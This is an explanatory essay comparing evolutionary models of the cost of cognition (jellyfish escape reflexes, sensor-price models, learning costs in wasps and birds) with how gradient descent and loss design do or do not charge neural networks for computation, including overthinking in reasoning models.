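# Do evolutionary models of the cost of thinking apply to AI trained by gradient descent?

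## What do cost-of-cognition models claim, and what would it mean for them to apply to AI?

Cost-of-cognition models are mathematical accounts, mostly from evolutionary biology, of when an animal does better by gathering and processing information and when it does better by following a simple fixed rule. The cost of cognition is whatever an organism or system gives up to sense, store, learn or compute. Biologists use "cognition" broadly. *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition* (Turner, Morgan and Griffiths, 2024) defines it as the acquisition, storage, retrieval and processing of information, a definition that covers jellyfish as well as apes. In these models, natural selection favours a costly way of processing information only where the benefit of better behaviour outweighs the cost. Whether the same reasoning holds for artificial neural networks is a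 separate question, because they don't eat or reproduce.

### A jellyfish and a sum

The small jellyfish *Aglantha digitale* flees when touched. Vibration receptors around the rim of its bell excite a giant nerve fibre that circles the rim, which excites eight more that run up the bell (Meech 2022, *Phylogenetics of swimming behaviour in Medusozoa*). All the swimming muscle then contracts within a tenth of a second. That single contraction drives the animal forward five body lengths, compared with about one for an ordinary slow swim (Meech, Mills and colleagues 2021, *Two swimming modes in Trachymedusae*). It uses a lot of energy, and the jellyfish does it rarely. No stage of the circuit compares the likelihood of a predator with the energy needed to flee.

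Some AI systems make the opposite error and think more than a problem needs. A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Reasoning models are language models that write out lengthy working before they answer. In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked an early reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, for the sum of 2 and 3. It reached the right answer within 39 tokens but continued to 901, giving 13 solutions. It counted objects, checked the result by subtraction, converted the numbers to binary and Roman numerals, and considered whether modular arithmetic might change the answer.

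Newer models still do this, though to a lesser degree. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) covers five reasoning models, and in each of them between 41% and 52% of the reasoning tokens came after the model had reached its final answer. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested 53 models on elementary tasks such as sorting and adding. Microsoft's Phi-4 averaged 379 tokens and got 79% right, while Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a version of the same size with extra training in reasoning, averaged 6,781 tokens and got 70%. Some of the long reasoning was useful, though, since capping the reasoning models at 1,024 tokens cut their accuracy from 72% to 44%.

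The extra tokens can be worthwhile on harder problems. Chen and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with the conventional Llama-3.3-70B. R1 used five times as many tokens on both primary-school word problems and competition mathematics, but it scored 1.5 percentage points higher on the word problems and 21 points higher on the competition mathematics. The comparison is rough because the models differ in more than whether they reason, but it shows how to ask the biologists' question about a machine, namely when the benefit of more processing justifies the resources it uses.

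### Rules, optimizers and behaviour that looks optimal

The jellyfish's escape is a heuristic, a simple rule that uses part of the available information and does not search for the best option. General-purpose optimization means choosing an action by comparing options against a goal, with a procedure that works in many situations. For example, a person can compare routes, prices and arrival times to plan a journey, and use the same procedure to choose a flat.

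A system is as-if optimal when it behaves as an optimizer would, whatever mechanism produces the behaviour. If selection has set the jellyfish's trigger to the sensitivity that a careful calculation would give, the animal is as-if optimal though it calculates nothing. Biologists often work at this level on purpose, and *Decision-Making From the Animal Perspective* (2019) points out that most models of animal decisions leave the underlying mechanism aside. Good behaviour therefore cannot show whether a system searches, and a long display of working cannot show it either. Chen and colleagues sorted QwQ's 13 solutions into seven strategies, and three of the 13 merely restated that 2 plus 3 equals 5.

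A rule can also be simple for reasons other than saving computation. *Computational evolution of decision-making strategies* (2015), a study of artificially evolved decision-makers, describes heuristics as strategies that ignore information to perform better in particular environments. Many stop at the first cue that clearly favours one option. A rule that uses few cues has fewer ways to mistake noise for a pattern, so it can perform better even when extra computation carries no penalty. Finding a heuristic inside a trained network would therefore not by itself show that anything had penalised the network for computing.

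### When a costly mechanism spreads

Take a default behaviour D, such as always fleeing, and a more elaborate mechanism M, such as fleeing only on good evidence. Let V be the average payoff from the choices each one produces, and C what each costs to have and use. The elaborate mechanism spreads only if

V(M) − V(D) > C(M) − C(D).

The left side is the gain from better choices and the right side is the extra cost. Suppose a right choice is worth 10 units, a wrong one is worth nothing, and the default is right 70% of the time. A new sense organ that raises that to 90% gains 2 units. It spreads if it costs 1.5 units and disappears if it costs 2.5, even though it improves choices in both cases.

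An animal that gets information for free can always ignore it, so its best average payoff cannot fall. *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial* (2017) starts from this result, adds a cost for collecting the information, and derives the conditions under which the information's value to the animal becomes negative. For example, if the best action is the same whatever the cue, the cue has no benefit, so any cost of collecting it is a net loss.

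The inequality is nearly true by definition, but its terms are hard to measure in living animals. *How does cognition determine an individual's fitness?* (Madden, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies that tested individual animals' cognitive performance and then followed their survival or breeding. More than 70% of the 211 relationships were not statistically significant, and most of the significant ones were positive. This is weak support for the idea that individuals with better cognitive performance generally survive or breed more successfully, but it doesn't refute the cost models, which predict costs that offset the gains. Selection may also have already spread the useful traits to every individual, leaving no differences to measure.

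### Running, building, storage and time

Four kinds of cost go into C. Running cost is the energy a mechanism uses while working or standing ready. Turner and colleagues cite a figure of 8% for the share of a blowfly's energy that its retina uses. In their own model, the prey animal bears the cost of its sensor whatever it decides. Building cost is what it takes to grow the tissue and wiring. *How does variation in the environment and individual cognition explain the existence of consistent behavioural differences?* (Niemelä, Vainikka and colleagues, 2012) treats both costs as inherent in cognition. It also points to a related trade-off, in which fruit flies with high learning ability live shorter lives and compete less well as larvae.

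Storing information also uses resources. *The evolution of lossy compression* (Marzen and DeDeo, 2015) models an organism that saves memory by not distinguishing between some things. It can safely put lions and tigers in one category, but not tigers and bushes. *Resource Limitations induce Phase Transitions in Biological Information Processing* (Tottori and Kobayashi, 2024) concludes that when resources are scarce, an organism that accumulates past signals may do no better than one that reacts only to the present signal. Finally, thinking takes time away from other activities. An animal that pauses to inspect something is not feeding, and it may be exposed to predators.

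Each of the four costs has a counterpart in a neural network. The running cost is the arithmetic in a forward pass (one run of the network from input to output) multiplied by the number of passes. A language model makes at least one pass for every token it writes. The building cost is training. The storage cost covers the network's adjustable numbers and its context, the stretch of text it can take into account at once. The time cost is the delay to the user and the use of hardware that could have served somebody else.

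Engineers call the computing, time and money used to run a trained model its inference cost. The customer pays the bill, not the network, and the amount can be hard to predict. Zou (2026) compared eight models in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* and found that one model may use 900% more thinking tokens than another on the same query, and that in 32% of pairings the model with the lower listed price cost more to use.

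### Natural selection and gradient descent

In an animal, all these costs reduce the same quantity, the number of surviving offspring. Individuals differ, some of the differences are heritable, and variants that leave more descendants become more common. Mutation produces these variants without regard to whether they are useful. Energy used to build an eye cannot also go into eggs, so the cost of the eye affects selection without anyone having to specify it.

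A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers that set how strongly each of its simple units affects the others. Large language models have billions of them. Training needs a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network's output is. An algorithm then works out, for every weight at once, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly, and moves them all a small step in the direction that reduces it:

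new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the loss.

This procedure is called gradient descent. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage for a language model, the loss is high whenever the model gave low probability to the next token in a huge body of text. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks, a scoring rule gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the choices behind the better attempts more probable. Afterwards the weights normally stay fixed. The model can still learn from its context, but this in-context learning doesn't change the weights.

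Evolution and gradient descent can look much alike in equations. Turner and colleagues assume that evolution climbs the slope of fitness in two traits, the animal's readiness to flee and the quality of its sensor, and they subtract a term from the slope for the sensor's burden on fitness. Gradient descent also follows a slope, in billions of dimensions. But the cost of electricity affects that slope only if a designer writes it into the loss or the reward, for instance as a length penalty that grows with the number of tokens the model produces.

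People also disagree about which biological process training resembles. On the forum LessWrong, CuriousApe11 (2023), in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, suggested that gradient descent corresponds to learning within one life, since evolution designed the brain's architecture and learning rules while engineers choose a network's by hand. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes largely agreed. Charlie Steiner, another contributor, replied that evolution may be the better analogy for systems that do a lot of meta-learning, in which slow training produces a system that can learn quickly within an episode. These arguments are informal, but the choice of analogy affects what counts as a "lifetime". It is a single episode or conversation if training corresponds to evolution, and the whole training run if training corresponds to learning. A prediction about lifetimes has to specify which meaning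 it uses before anyone can test it.

### Seven predictions

The inequality, with some assumptions about how animals live, yields seven predictions.

1. Information goes unused when processing it costs more than it gains. A system that pays nothing for processing has no such reason to ignore a useful cue.

2. Lopsided error costs favour biased rules. For small prey, a needless dash wastes energy and a missed predator is fatal, so the animal should bolt at faint rustles that are usually harmless, a result that biologists derive from signal detection theory.

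3. Learning pays when conditions vary between lifetimes and hold still within them. If nothing varies, an inborn response does the job without the expense, and if everything shifts too fast, what the animal learned is already out of date. Niemelä and colleagues accordingly expect flexible behaviour in moderately variable environments and fixed routines at both extremes, though they offer this as an untested framework.

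4. Longer lives favour learning. The learner makes its mistakes early and collects the benefit for as long as it lives. Madden and colleagues note in passing that animals which live longer have more opportunity to profit from what they learn.

5. When situations outnumber storage, a general procedure displaces stored responses. A table of every sum of two numbers from 0 to 999 has a million entries, while the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying fits on a card. Marzen and DeDeo's organism shows another way out, which is to lump situations together and accept some errors.

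6. Effort follows stakes and difficulty. Thinking should continue while the next step is likely to improve the decision by more than the step costs, and then stop. Present models fit this badly, according to *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, which reports overlong reasoning on simple problems and too little on complex ones.

7. Risk shared by a whole population favours rules with steady returns. Suppose one rule multiplies a lineage by 3 in good years and by 0.2 in bad ones, and good and bad years are equally common. Its average multiplier is 1.6, yet each pair of years leaves the lineage at 0.6 of its former size. A rule that returns a dull 1.1 every year outlasts it.

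### Three senses in which a model can transfer

The claim that such a prediction "applies to AI" can mean three things. The weakest is that the same mathematical form holds, in which the balance between the benefit of better choices and the cost of processing decides which mechanism survives. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) describes a case in which engineers deliberately built this form into a model. Psychologists who study resource rationality, the best use of limited computation, define the value of a computation as the expected improvement in a decision minus the cost of deliberating. A 2024 training method called Rational Metareasoning similarly rewards a language model for how much its written reasoning raises the probability of the correct answer, minus a penalty for each token. Models trained this way wrote shorter reasoning for easy problems and longer reasoning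 for hard ones.

A stronger claim is that the parameter values carry over as well, so that an engineer could use the point at which a fly should stop investing in its eyes to work out where a network should stop. There is little reason to expect this, because the fly's values depend on how much energy its tissue uses and what else it could do with that energy, while a network's depend on hardware, electricity prices and whatever penalty its designers chose.

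Or the claim may be that the same selection process is at work, with a population of varying individuals, inheritance, and differences in reproduction. The survey *the roots of rationality* lists six processes that can fit behaviour to circumstances, including thinking, learning, market selection and genetic evolution. So a prediction can hold in the first sense alone, with different numbers and no natural selection, if it needs only a score with the costs already deducted and some process that keeps whatever scores better. The prediction that effort follows difficulty seems to be of this kind. The predicted preference for steady returns requires more, because it depends on a lineage that multiplies from year to year and can die out.

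## How does a price on information produce simple rules in animals?

The idea that animals don't use information when its price is too high is hard to check without specifying what the animal senses, what it can do and how much each mistake harms it. Turner and colleagues specify these for a prey animal such as the jellyfish *Aglantha*. Their model puts a price on the animal's sense organ and lets selection set both how good the organ is and how readily the animal acts on what it detects. The price affects these two traits quite differently.

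### The price of a sensor

A predator is present with probability p, and the animal either flees or stays. Each of the four outcomes has a payoff in lifetime fitness. Fleeing when there is a predator is a hit, worth vh, and staying is a miss, worth vm. Fleeing when there is no predator is a false alarm, worth vf, and staying is a correct rejection, worth vc. Fleeing is better when there is a predator, so vh is larger than vm, and staying is better otherwise, so vc is larger than vf.

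The animal must judge whether a predator is present from a cue alone, such as a touch, whose strength varies at random along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The curve centres on 0 without a predator and on y with one, so sensor quality y is the distance between the two centres. At y = 0 the cue carries no information, and as y grows the curves overlap less and mistakes become rarer. Each unit of y uses an amount of energy k that the body could have used elsewhere, whether or not a predator ever comes.

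The animal flees when the cue exceeds a threshold. An unbiased threshold lies at y/2, halfway between the peaks of the two curves, and the bias x is the actual threshold minus y/2. Turner and colleagues call an animal with a negative x gullible, because it flees on weak evidence, and one with a positive x fastidious, because it waits for strong evidence. If Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below z, the animal stays with probability Φ(x + y/2) when there is no predator and Φ(x − y/2) when there is one.

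Its competitor has no sensor and flees all the time, as a jellyfish without touch receptors might swim briskly without pause. This animal never misses a predator, but it wastes energy whenever none is around. It earns vh·p + vf·(1 − p). The animal with a sensor does differently only on the occasions when it stays put. If it is right to stay, it gains vc − vf over its competitor, and if it is wrong it loses vh − vm. A rare mutant with a sensor therefore spreads when

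(vc − vf)(1 − p)Φ(x + y/2) − (vh − vm)pΦ(x − y/2) > ky.

Dividing both sides by (vh − vm)p leaves only two quantities that describe the environment and the price:

γΦ(x + y/2) − Φ(x − y/2) > κy,

where γ = (vc − vf)(1 − p) / (vh − vm)p and κ = k / (vh − vm)p.

The first, γ, compares what the animal stands to gain by not fleeing needlessly with what it stands to lose by missing predators. It lies between 0 and 1 because Turner and colleagues assume that an animal without information does best by always fleeing. When γ is near 1, both kinds of error matter about equally, and they call the environment complex. When γ is near 0, avoiding predators is nearly all that matters, and always fleeing works almost as well as using any sensor could. The second, κ, is the price of a unit of sensor quality relative to what the animal stands to lose by missing a predator. The same organ therefore has a lower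 relative price for an animal in great danger than for one in little danger.

### Which sensors pay

Turner and colleagues illustrate the condition with p = 0.25, vh = 40, vm = 0, vc = 7, vf = 0.33 and k = 1. These values give γ = (6.67 × 0.75) / (40 × 0.25), or about 0.50, and κ = 1/10, or 0.10. The table applies the condition to four animals facing these predators.

| Sensor quality y | Bias x | Predators missed | Needless flights when safe | Gain | Price κy | Does it spread? |
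|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.5 | 7% | 31% | 0.28 | 0.20 | Yes |
| 0.5 | −1 | 11% | 77% | 0.008 | 0.05 | No, unless the price falls below 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 40% | 40% | −0.10 | 0.05 | No, even if the sensor is free |
| 2.84 | −0.24 | 5% | 12% | 0.39 | 0.28 | Yes, with the largest surplus |

The animal with the good sensor (y = 2) stays put on 69% of safe occasions and 7% of dangerous ones, so its gain is 0.50 × 0.69 − 0.07 = 0.28, which exceeds the sensor's price of 0.20. The animal with the poor sensor and a strong bias gains 0.008, less than its sensor's price of 0.05. It would spread if the price were below 0.008. Even the best bias for that sensor (about −1.39) raises the gain only to 0.013. With these figures, no sensor with a quality below about 1.05 produces a gain that matches its price, whatever the bias.

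The unbiased animal with the poor sensor fails instead because it misses 40% of predators, and the energy it saves by staying calm doesn't make up for that. But lowering x can always make a free sensor worth having, however poor it is. As x falls, both probabilities of staying put shrink, but the chance of staying when a predator is present shrinks much faster, so the gain eventually turns positive. In this model, then, an animal does better to ignore a cue only if the price is too high or its bias is badly set. Turner and colleagues expect new mutants to have crude sensors and random biases, so badly set biases are a real obstacle. A mutant outside the boundary disappears before selection can improve its bias.

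### Biased rules without a price

Once animals with sensors have taken over, selection goes on adjusting both traits. The slope of fitness with respect to bias is zero when

x = ln γ / y.

The price k does not appear. Since γ is below 1, its logarithm is negative and the best animal is gullible. So the second prediction, that biased rules do better when one kind of error is more harmful than the other, holds even if sensing and processing carry no penalty, as long as the sensor is imperfect.

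The price affects bias indirectly, through the quality of the sensor that selection favors. Improving a sensor has diminishing returns, and with the figures above, further improvement stops being worthwhile at a quality of y = 2.84, where the best bias is −0.24. At a tenth of the price, the best sensor has a quality of about 5.2 and the bias shrinks to −0.13. If quality were free and unlimited, the animal would end up with a near-perfect sensor and almost no bias. At zero price, a bias therefore lasts only where something else keeps the information imperfect, such as murky water or a predator that resembles drifting weed.

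How much an animal invests in a sensor depends on the sum of the two error costs, while its bias depends on the difference between them. A deadlier predator raises both the sum and the difference, which could explain why some animals have keen senses and still act on faint evidence. Turner and colleagues point to mosquitoes that specialise in humans, which detect human odour reliably and also have a strong tendency to attack when they smell it.

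A deadlier predator can also have the opposite effect. In another of their examples, the payoff for a missed predator falls from 35 to 0, which lowers γ from 0.86 to 0.43. By the condition above, an unbiased animal with a sensor quality of 1 easily beats the constant fleer before the change and loses to it afterwards. One with a quality of 2 beats it both before and after, and then evolves a better sensor. Whether a species uses a cue can therefore depend on how good its sensor was when conditions changed, as well as on the current price of information.

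The model leaves out learning within a lifetime, which David Stephens modelled separately. It also leaves out how animals divide limited memory among many situations, and it assumes that evolution can change sensor quality and bias independently, with no gene linking the two.

### Body fat as a memory

A simple rule can also replace more elaborate processing while still responding to the environment. *Trust your gut* (Higginson, Fawcett and colleagues, 2018) models an animal the size of a small bird trying to survive a winter of 2,000 hours. Food is easier to find in good periods than in bad ones, and the animal cannot directly observe which it is in. It chooses how intensively to forage. Foraging more brings more food but also more exposure to predators, and carrying more fat makes it less manoeuvrable and so easier to catch.

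They compared a learner with a simpler animal. After each success or failure, the learner uses Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, to estimate how likely it is that conditions are currently good. The simpler animal keeps no record of its foraging and responds only to its current energy reserves. Reserves build up when food is plentiful and run down when it is scarce, so they carry information about the recent past. The researchers computed the simpler animal's best foraging response to each level of reserves, assuming that natural selection would have found it.

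The difference in survival between the two was under 1% in most of the simulated conditions. It was 0.04% in the baseline case, where good and bad periods last 100 hours on average and an hour of full-time foraging finds food with probability 0.7 in good periods and 0.3 in bad ones. Over 2,000 hours, the machinery for learning would cancel that advantage if it raised the risk of death by even one in a million per hour. The usual objection that nobody knows how much learning reduces survival matters less here, because almost any reduction would be enough to cancel the advantage.

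The learner had a clear advantage only when good and bad periods differed greatly and each lasted around 20 hours, too short for reserves to catch up. When Higginson and colleagues assumed, arbitrarily, that learning cost twice as much as the reserve rule, learning was also worthwhile in some environments with subtle, infrequent changes. Slow changes suit a learner less than they might seem to, because they also give reserves time to become a reliable guide.

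They could not prove that their method had found the best possible reserve rule, and if it missed a better one, the true gap is even smaller. The more serious limit is that their animal's fat reserves happen to track what it needs to know, whereas fat reserves would not tell an animal where it had hidden its food.

### Simple rules that save no energy

When a simple rule does almost as well as an elaborate one, a small price on information is enough to favour the simple rule. There is also reason to expect simple rules when running costs are zero, partly because elaborate rules often depend on assumptions that may be wrong. Higginson and colleagues tested this by moving their animals into environments that changed faster or slower than the ones they were adapted to. One animal always knew whether conditions were currently good. It did best of all when its expectations about the future were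 correct, but when they were wrong, it often did worse than the learner and the animal relying on reserves. It knew when food was scarce but misjudged how long the scarcity would last, so it planned badly.

When periods were longer than the animals expected, the reserve rule beat the learner, and an even simpler rule that always assumed bad conditions sometimes beat both. When conditions changed faster than expected, the learner did better. So the advantage of simple rules under poor information depends on what the animal is wrong about. Higginson and colleagues still expect selection to favour simpler strategies where information is unreliable.

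Selection may also find simple rules more easily. Zhang and Geisler (2025), in *Optimal visual search with highly heuristic decision rules*, asked four people to find a small striped target at one of 19 possible positions in a noisy image shown for a quarter of a second, or to report that it was absent. The best possible strategy computes a score for each position,

ln p + d′R − ½d′²,

and picks the position with the highest one. Here p is the prior probability that the target is there, R is the strength of the visual response at that position, and d′ is how detectable the target is there, which falls off away from the centre of gaze. To apply this exactly, the brain would need to know 19 detectabilities and 19 prior probabilities. In natural scenes the detectabilities change each time the eye moves.

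In simulations, Zhang and Geisler replaced all the detectabilities with a single fixed number, as if the target were equally visible everywhere. This was almost exactly as accurate as the best strategy, and it stayed close even when they varied the true detectabilities at random on every trial. A crude assumption about where targets tend to appear also did nearly as well as the true prior probabilities. People in the experiment did slightly better than the calculated optimum. Zhang and Geisler suggest that the calculation underestimated what people could see, because noise shared across the visual field hurts performance when a person judges one known position but largely cancels out when they compare many positions.

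Because a wide range of rules work, Zhang and Geisler infer that it is "relatively easier for evolution to find such decision rules". They did not simulate evolution. Their inference rests on the idea that if thousands of settings are nearly as good as the best one, a blind search will soon reach one of them. This argument does not depend on energy, since the crude rule still takes in all 19 positions at once. But the rule can be crude only in some respects. Performance falls if the rule ignores positions where the target might be, if it badly misjudges how often there is no target, or if the visual system does not first adjust its responses for local differences in brightness and contrast.

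The argument is weaker for a whole repertoire of rules. Psychologists who study heuristics often describe the mind as an adaptive toolbox, a collection of simple rules and a way of choosing the right one for each situation. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2019) formalised this idea in *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*. In their version, each rule checks cues in a fixed order and takes the action attached to the first cue that applies, and a selector of the same form decides which rule to use. They proved that finding even an adequate toolbox is computationally intractable, meaning the resources needed to guarantee success become astronomical as the environment grows. Letting the toolbox evolve together with its environment does not remove the problem.

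Rich and colleagues' result covers any process of adaptation, including learning, so it would apply to trained networks as well as to evolving species. The proof is about guaranteed success, so evolution could still succeed in the environments animals actually live in, which may be much easier than the worst case. Rich and colleagues conclude that the toolbox theory is incomplete, not that it is false. But finding one good rule easily does not show that a well-organised set of rules is easy to find.

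### How well do biologists know the price?

Measurements support the claim that nervous systems use a lot of energy. The blowfly's retina accounts for an estimated 8% of the fly's resting metabolism, according to a review by Niven and Laughlin (2008), *Energy limitation as a selective pressure on the evolution of sensory systems*. BioNumbers, a Harvard database of biological measurements, gives 10% for the same species. The human brain makes up 2% of the body's mass and uses about 20% of its resting energy.

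Much of this energy goes on keeping cells ready. *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding* (Niven, Anderson and Laughlin, 2007) used recordings and an electrical model to estimate the energy use of light-sensitive cells in four species of fly. In complete darkness the cells still used about 20% of their maximum, which supports the assumption by Turner and colleagues that an animal's sensor uses energy whatever happens. Blood flow to the cortex can also stay constant when oxygen has to last. In simulated dives, Weddell seals cut blood flow substantially to the heart and liver and partly to the retina, but not to the cortex.

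The assumption that each unit of sensor quality costs the same is less secure. The fastest cells that Niven and colleagues measured, in a fleshfly, transmitted about 1,100 bits per second, compared with about 200 in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. That is less than a sixfold difference, yet energy use at the brightest light levels differed about 25-fold across the four species. Bits per second are not the same measure as y, so these numbers can't be used directly in the model. But if energy use rises with sensor quality in a similar way, good sensors cost more than the model assumes, and selection would produce lower-quality sensors and a stronger bias.

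It is harder to show that these energy demands have shaped whole animals. Niven and Laughlin report that mammals with large brains for their size do not have a correspondingly high resting metabolism, perhaps because they save energy on other organs such as the gut. Mexican cavefish, which live in the dark, have lost their eyes and the part of the brain that served them, and researchers quoted by Lund University attribute the loss to the energy the visual system uses. That fits the model, since a sensor that detects nothing is not worth any energy. But damaging mutations would also accumulate in an unused eye, even if it took no energy to maintain.

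Evidence that learning itself drains an animal's resources is mixed. *What are the costs of learning?* (Liefting, Rohmann and colleagues, 2019) studied a parasitoid wasp, *Nasonia vitripennis*, that lays its eggs in fly pupae. Females spent an hour with a host on blue or yellow paper, and a day later the researchers tested whether they preferred that colour. The researchers selected for fast learning over ten generations, and the average score rose from 23 to 34 on a scale where 0 means no learned preference and 100 a perfect one. The fast learners and unselected wasps had similar fat reserves, body size, egg counts and numbers of offspring, and their memory faded in the same pattern over five days.

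The estimated death rate of the fast learners was 22% higher, but the uncertainty ranged from 12% lower to 69% higher, so the study does not rule out a much shorter lifespan. The wasps also had honey and water throughout, which may have hidden disadvantages that matter when food is scarce. After 22 generations without further selection, the fast learners had lost some of their advantage over the unselected wasps but were still well ahead. Liefting and colleagues interpret this slow decline as a sign that fast learning has only a small disadvantage. They suggest that the time spent learning and the mistakes made meanwhile may be a larger disadvantage. Selection experiments on fruit flies had found more pronounced disadvantages.

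Even a clear association between good learning and poor survival would not prove that the two compete for energy. Zwoinska, Paida and colleagues (2025) point out in *Nematode mind* that shared genes or developmental pathways can produce the same pattern. In their study, roundworms with a mutation in a single gene that helps to regulate many others matured faster, died sooner under stressful light and, in one of two statistical analyses, were worse at learning to avoid a smell.

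It is also uncertain whether the simpler mechanism always uses fewer resources. *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* argues that an animal may gain a sophisticated ability by reusing existing brain tissue, with no additional resources, while apparently simple tasks such as forming an association can need considerable neural resources. The resources a task needs can also change with practice. *Learning Shapes the Energy Cost of Neural Tasks* reports glucose measurements showing that the brains of freely moving mice used less fuel on a task as the mice learned it. The model treats the price k as a constant, but for a real animal it may depend on what the animal already knows.

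Field studies have not settled the matter. In the review by Madden and colleagues, 14 of the 62 significant relationships between cognitive performance and fitness were negative. These could reflect costs of cognition, but the reviewers could not distinguish that explanation from others, such as a benefit from learning more slowly. Larger studies were less likely to find any relationship, which suggests that some published effects are due to chance. More than two-thirds of the significant relationships held only in some cases, such as in one sex or in animals in a particular condition.

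Healy (2025) explains in *Demonstrating the reproductive consequences of cognition* that body size and condition affect reproductive success more than cognition does, so any contribution from cognition is hard to detect. None of the studies that Madden and colleagues reviewed measured an animal's total contribution to future generations. The closest counted the young that survived from a single year's breeding, so a small cost spread over a long life would not have shown up.

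## Does training charge a network anything for computing?

Biologists don't know exactly how much a better sensor costs a real animal, a cost represented by k in the model by Turner and colleagues. In a standard neural network, k is zero in one important sense, because once engineers have fixed the network's size, a subtle computation uses exactly as much arithmetic as a crude one.

### The same arithmetic whatever the weights

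A network passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs computes each output by multiplying every input by a weight, adding up the products and applying a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Computing all 1,000 outputs takes a million multiplications and about a million additions. If training leaves 900,000 of the weights at zero, the layer still does a million multiplications, most of them by zero.

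Suppose the designers nevertheless added the electricity to the loss:

total loss = error + price × number of operations.

The number of operations doesn't depend on the weights, so the second term adds nothing to the gradient and doesn't change training. The inequality for when a costly mechanism spreads therefore has an extra cost of zero, and any improvement in the network's output satisfies it.

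Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch (2026), in *Constrained Hebbian Learning Supports Efficient Representational Allocation under Structural Constraints*, contrast artificial networks with the brain, which spends a substantial share of its energy keeping synapses working. Ordinary processors carry out every operation however weak the connection, so a redundant weight uses no more energy than a useful one, and engineers can widen networks without regard to the limits that the brain faces. They cite research on two image classifiers, AlexNet and VGG-16, in which removing a large fraction of the weights barely changed accuracy.

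A bigger network uses more electricity, but engineers choose its size before training begins, and gradient descent cannot add or remove a layer. Electricity use therefore affects which networks people build, but not what training does inside a given network.

Some designs make the amount of arithmetic depend on the input. With sparse activation, the software or hardware skips units whose output is zero. With early exit, a network stops partway through its layers if an intermediate answer already has a high enough probability. Expert routing sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, but the number per token is usually fixed, so the total arithmetic hardly varies. The arithmetic varies most in text generation, where every further token adds to it. Even in these designs, if the loss counts only errors, training does not push a network that could stop at layer 10 to do so.

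### What networks run short of

Networks don't learn arbitrarily elaborate solutions, so something other than energy must limit them. One candidate is capacity, since each layer has a fixed number of units. When all of them are in use, a new computation can develop only by displacing an old one or sharing units with it. The organism in Marzen and DeDeo's model faces a similar limit. Storing information takes resources, so it puts lions and tigers in one category.

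A capacity limit and a penalty on size are closely related. Suppose training minimises error + β × size, where β is the penalty per unit of size. The solution must be the most accurate one of its size, since a more accurate one of the same size would have a lower total. Binz and Endres (2019), in *Where Do Heuristics Come From?*, accordingly treat the choice of a penalty strength as an implicit choice of a limit. A limit can be converted into a penalty only under some mathematical conditions, and the penalty is zero if the network has spare capacity.

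A network's capacity differs from an animal's energy. An animal that loses a useless organ can put the energy into eggs, but freeing a unit in a network is useful only if some other computation needs it. The capacity a computation uses also depends little on how often it runs. A circuit that matters for one input in a million takes up as many weights as one that matters every time, so a network short of capacity should handle rare situations crudely, including those where a careful answer would be very valuable.

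Depth is more like a time limit. A network with 80 layers can carry out at most 80 layers' worth of consecutive steps in one forward pass, which restricts how much it could search over options internally. But using all 80 layers carries no penalty, because the network gains nothing by finishing after 10.

Another substitute for energy is weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step:

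new weight = (1 − ηλ) × old weight − η × gradient of the error,

where η is the step size and λ the strength of the decay. Adding a penalty of ½λ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss has this effect under plain gradient descent. Any weight that doesn't help to reduce the error fades away, much as an unused synapse might. Weight decay is therefore the closest thing in ordinary training to the upkeep part of an animal's running cost. However, it penalises the size of weights, and a weight of zero takes part in as many multiplications as any other. Squaring also favours faint connections over few connections. One weight of 1 adds 1 to the sum of squares, while ten weights of 0.1 add only 0.1, although ten synapses would probably take more upkeep than one.

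The size of a weight is also a poor measure of how much information it holds. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) point out that 0.02234 (1117/50,000) is smaller than 0.1 (1/10) but takes more bits to write down. They built small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and carry information forward, to solve language tasks such as bracket matching exactly. They then trained these networks further to see whether each kind of penalty preserved the solution. On the three tasks where gradient descent was possible, training moved the networks away from the exact solution and made their predictions worse, with or without the usual penalties on weight size.

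Abudy and colleagues also tried a penalty on the network's description length, the number of bits needed to write down its structure and weights. Description length changes in jumps, so gradient descent cannot use it. They instead ran a genetic algorithm, which mutates a population of networks and keeps the better ones. On a task based on a tiny fragment of English, the error on new sentences ended 2% above the theoretical minimum with the description-length penalty, 21% above it with a penalty on squared weights, and 39% above it with only a limit on size. The description-length penalty also cut the network from 870 bits to 414. An exact rule often takes fewer bits to store than the quirks of a particular training sample, so a penalty on storage can favour an exact rule over an approximate one. Penalties therefore don't always produce crude behaviour.

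The remaining candidate is the amount of data and the number of training steps needed to find a solution. Gradient descent first builds whatever is quickest to learn, and once the error is small, little pressure remains to find anything else. This is one source of simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simpler functions before, or instead of, complex ones that fit as well. Whittington and Dorrell (2026) suggest in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* that such biases explain why trained networks often end up with solutions like the brain's, but they describe the biases as poorly understood.

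Their main example is a small classification problem from Jarvis and colleagues. Four points lie at the corners of a square, and the two classes occupy opposite corners, so no straight line separates them. A third coordinate also separates the classes by a distance Δ. A network uses two units to read the third coordinate when Δ is large, and four units, one for each point, when Δ is small. Jarvis and colleagues explained the switch by arguing that the network ends up with whichever solution training builds faster. Whittington and Dorrell show that an energy penalty predicts the same switch, because which solution uses less energy depends on Δ. A small Δ both slows learning and requires large weights to read, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart by looking at the finished network.

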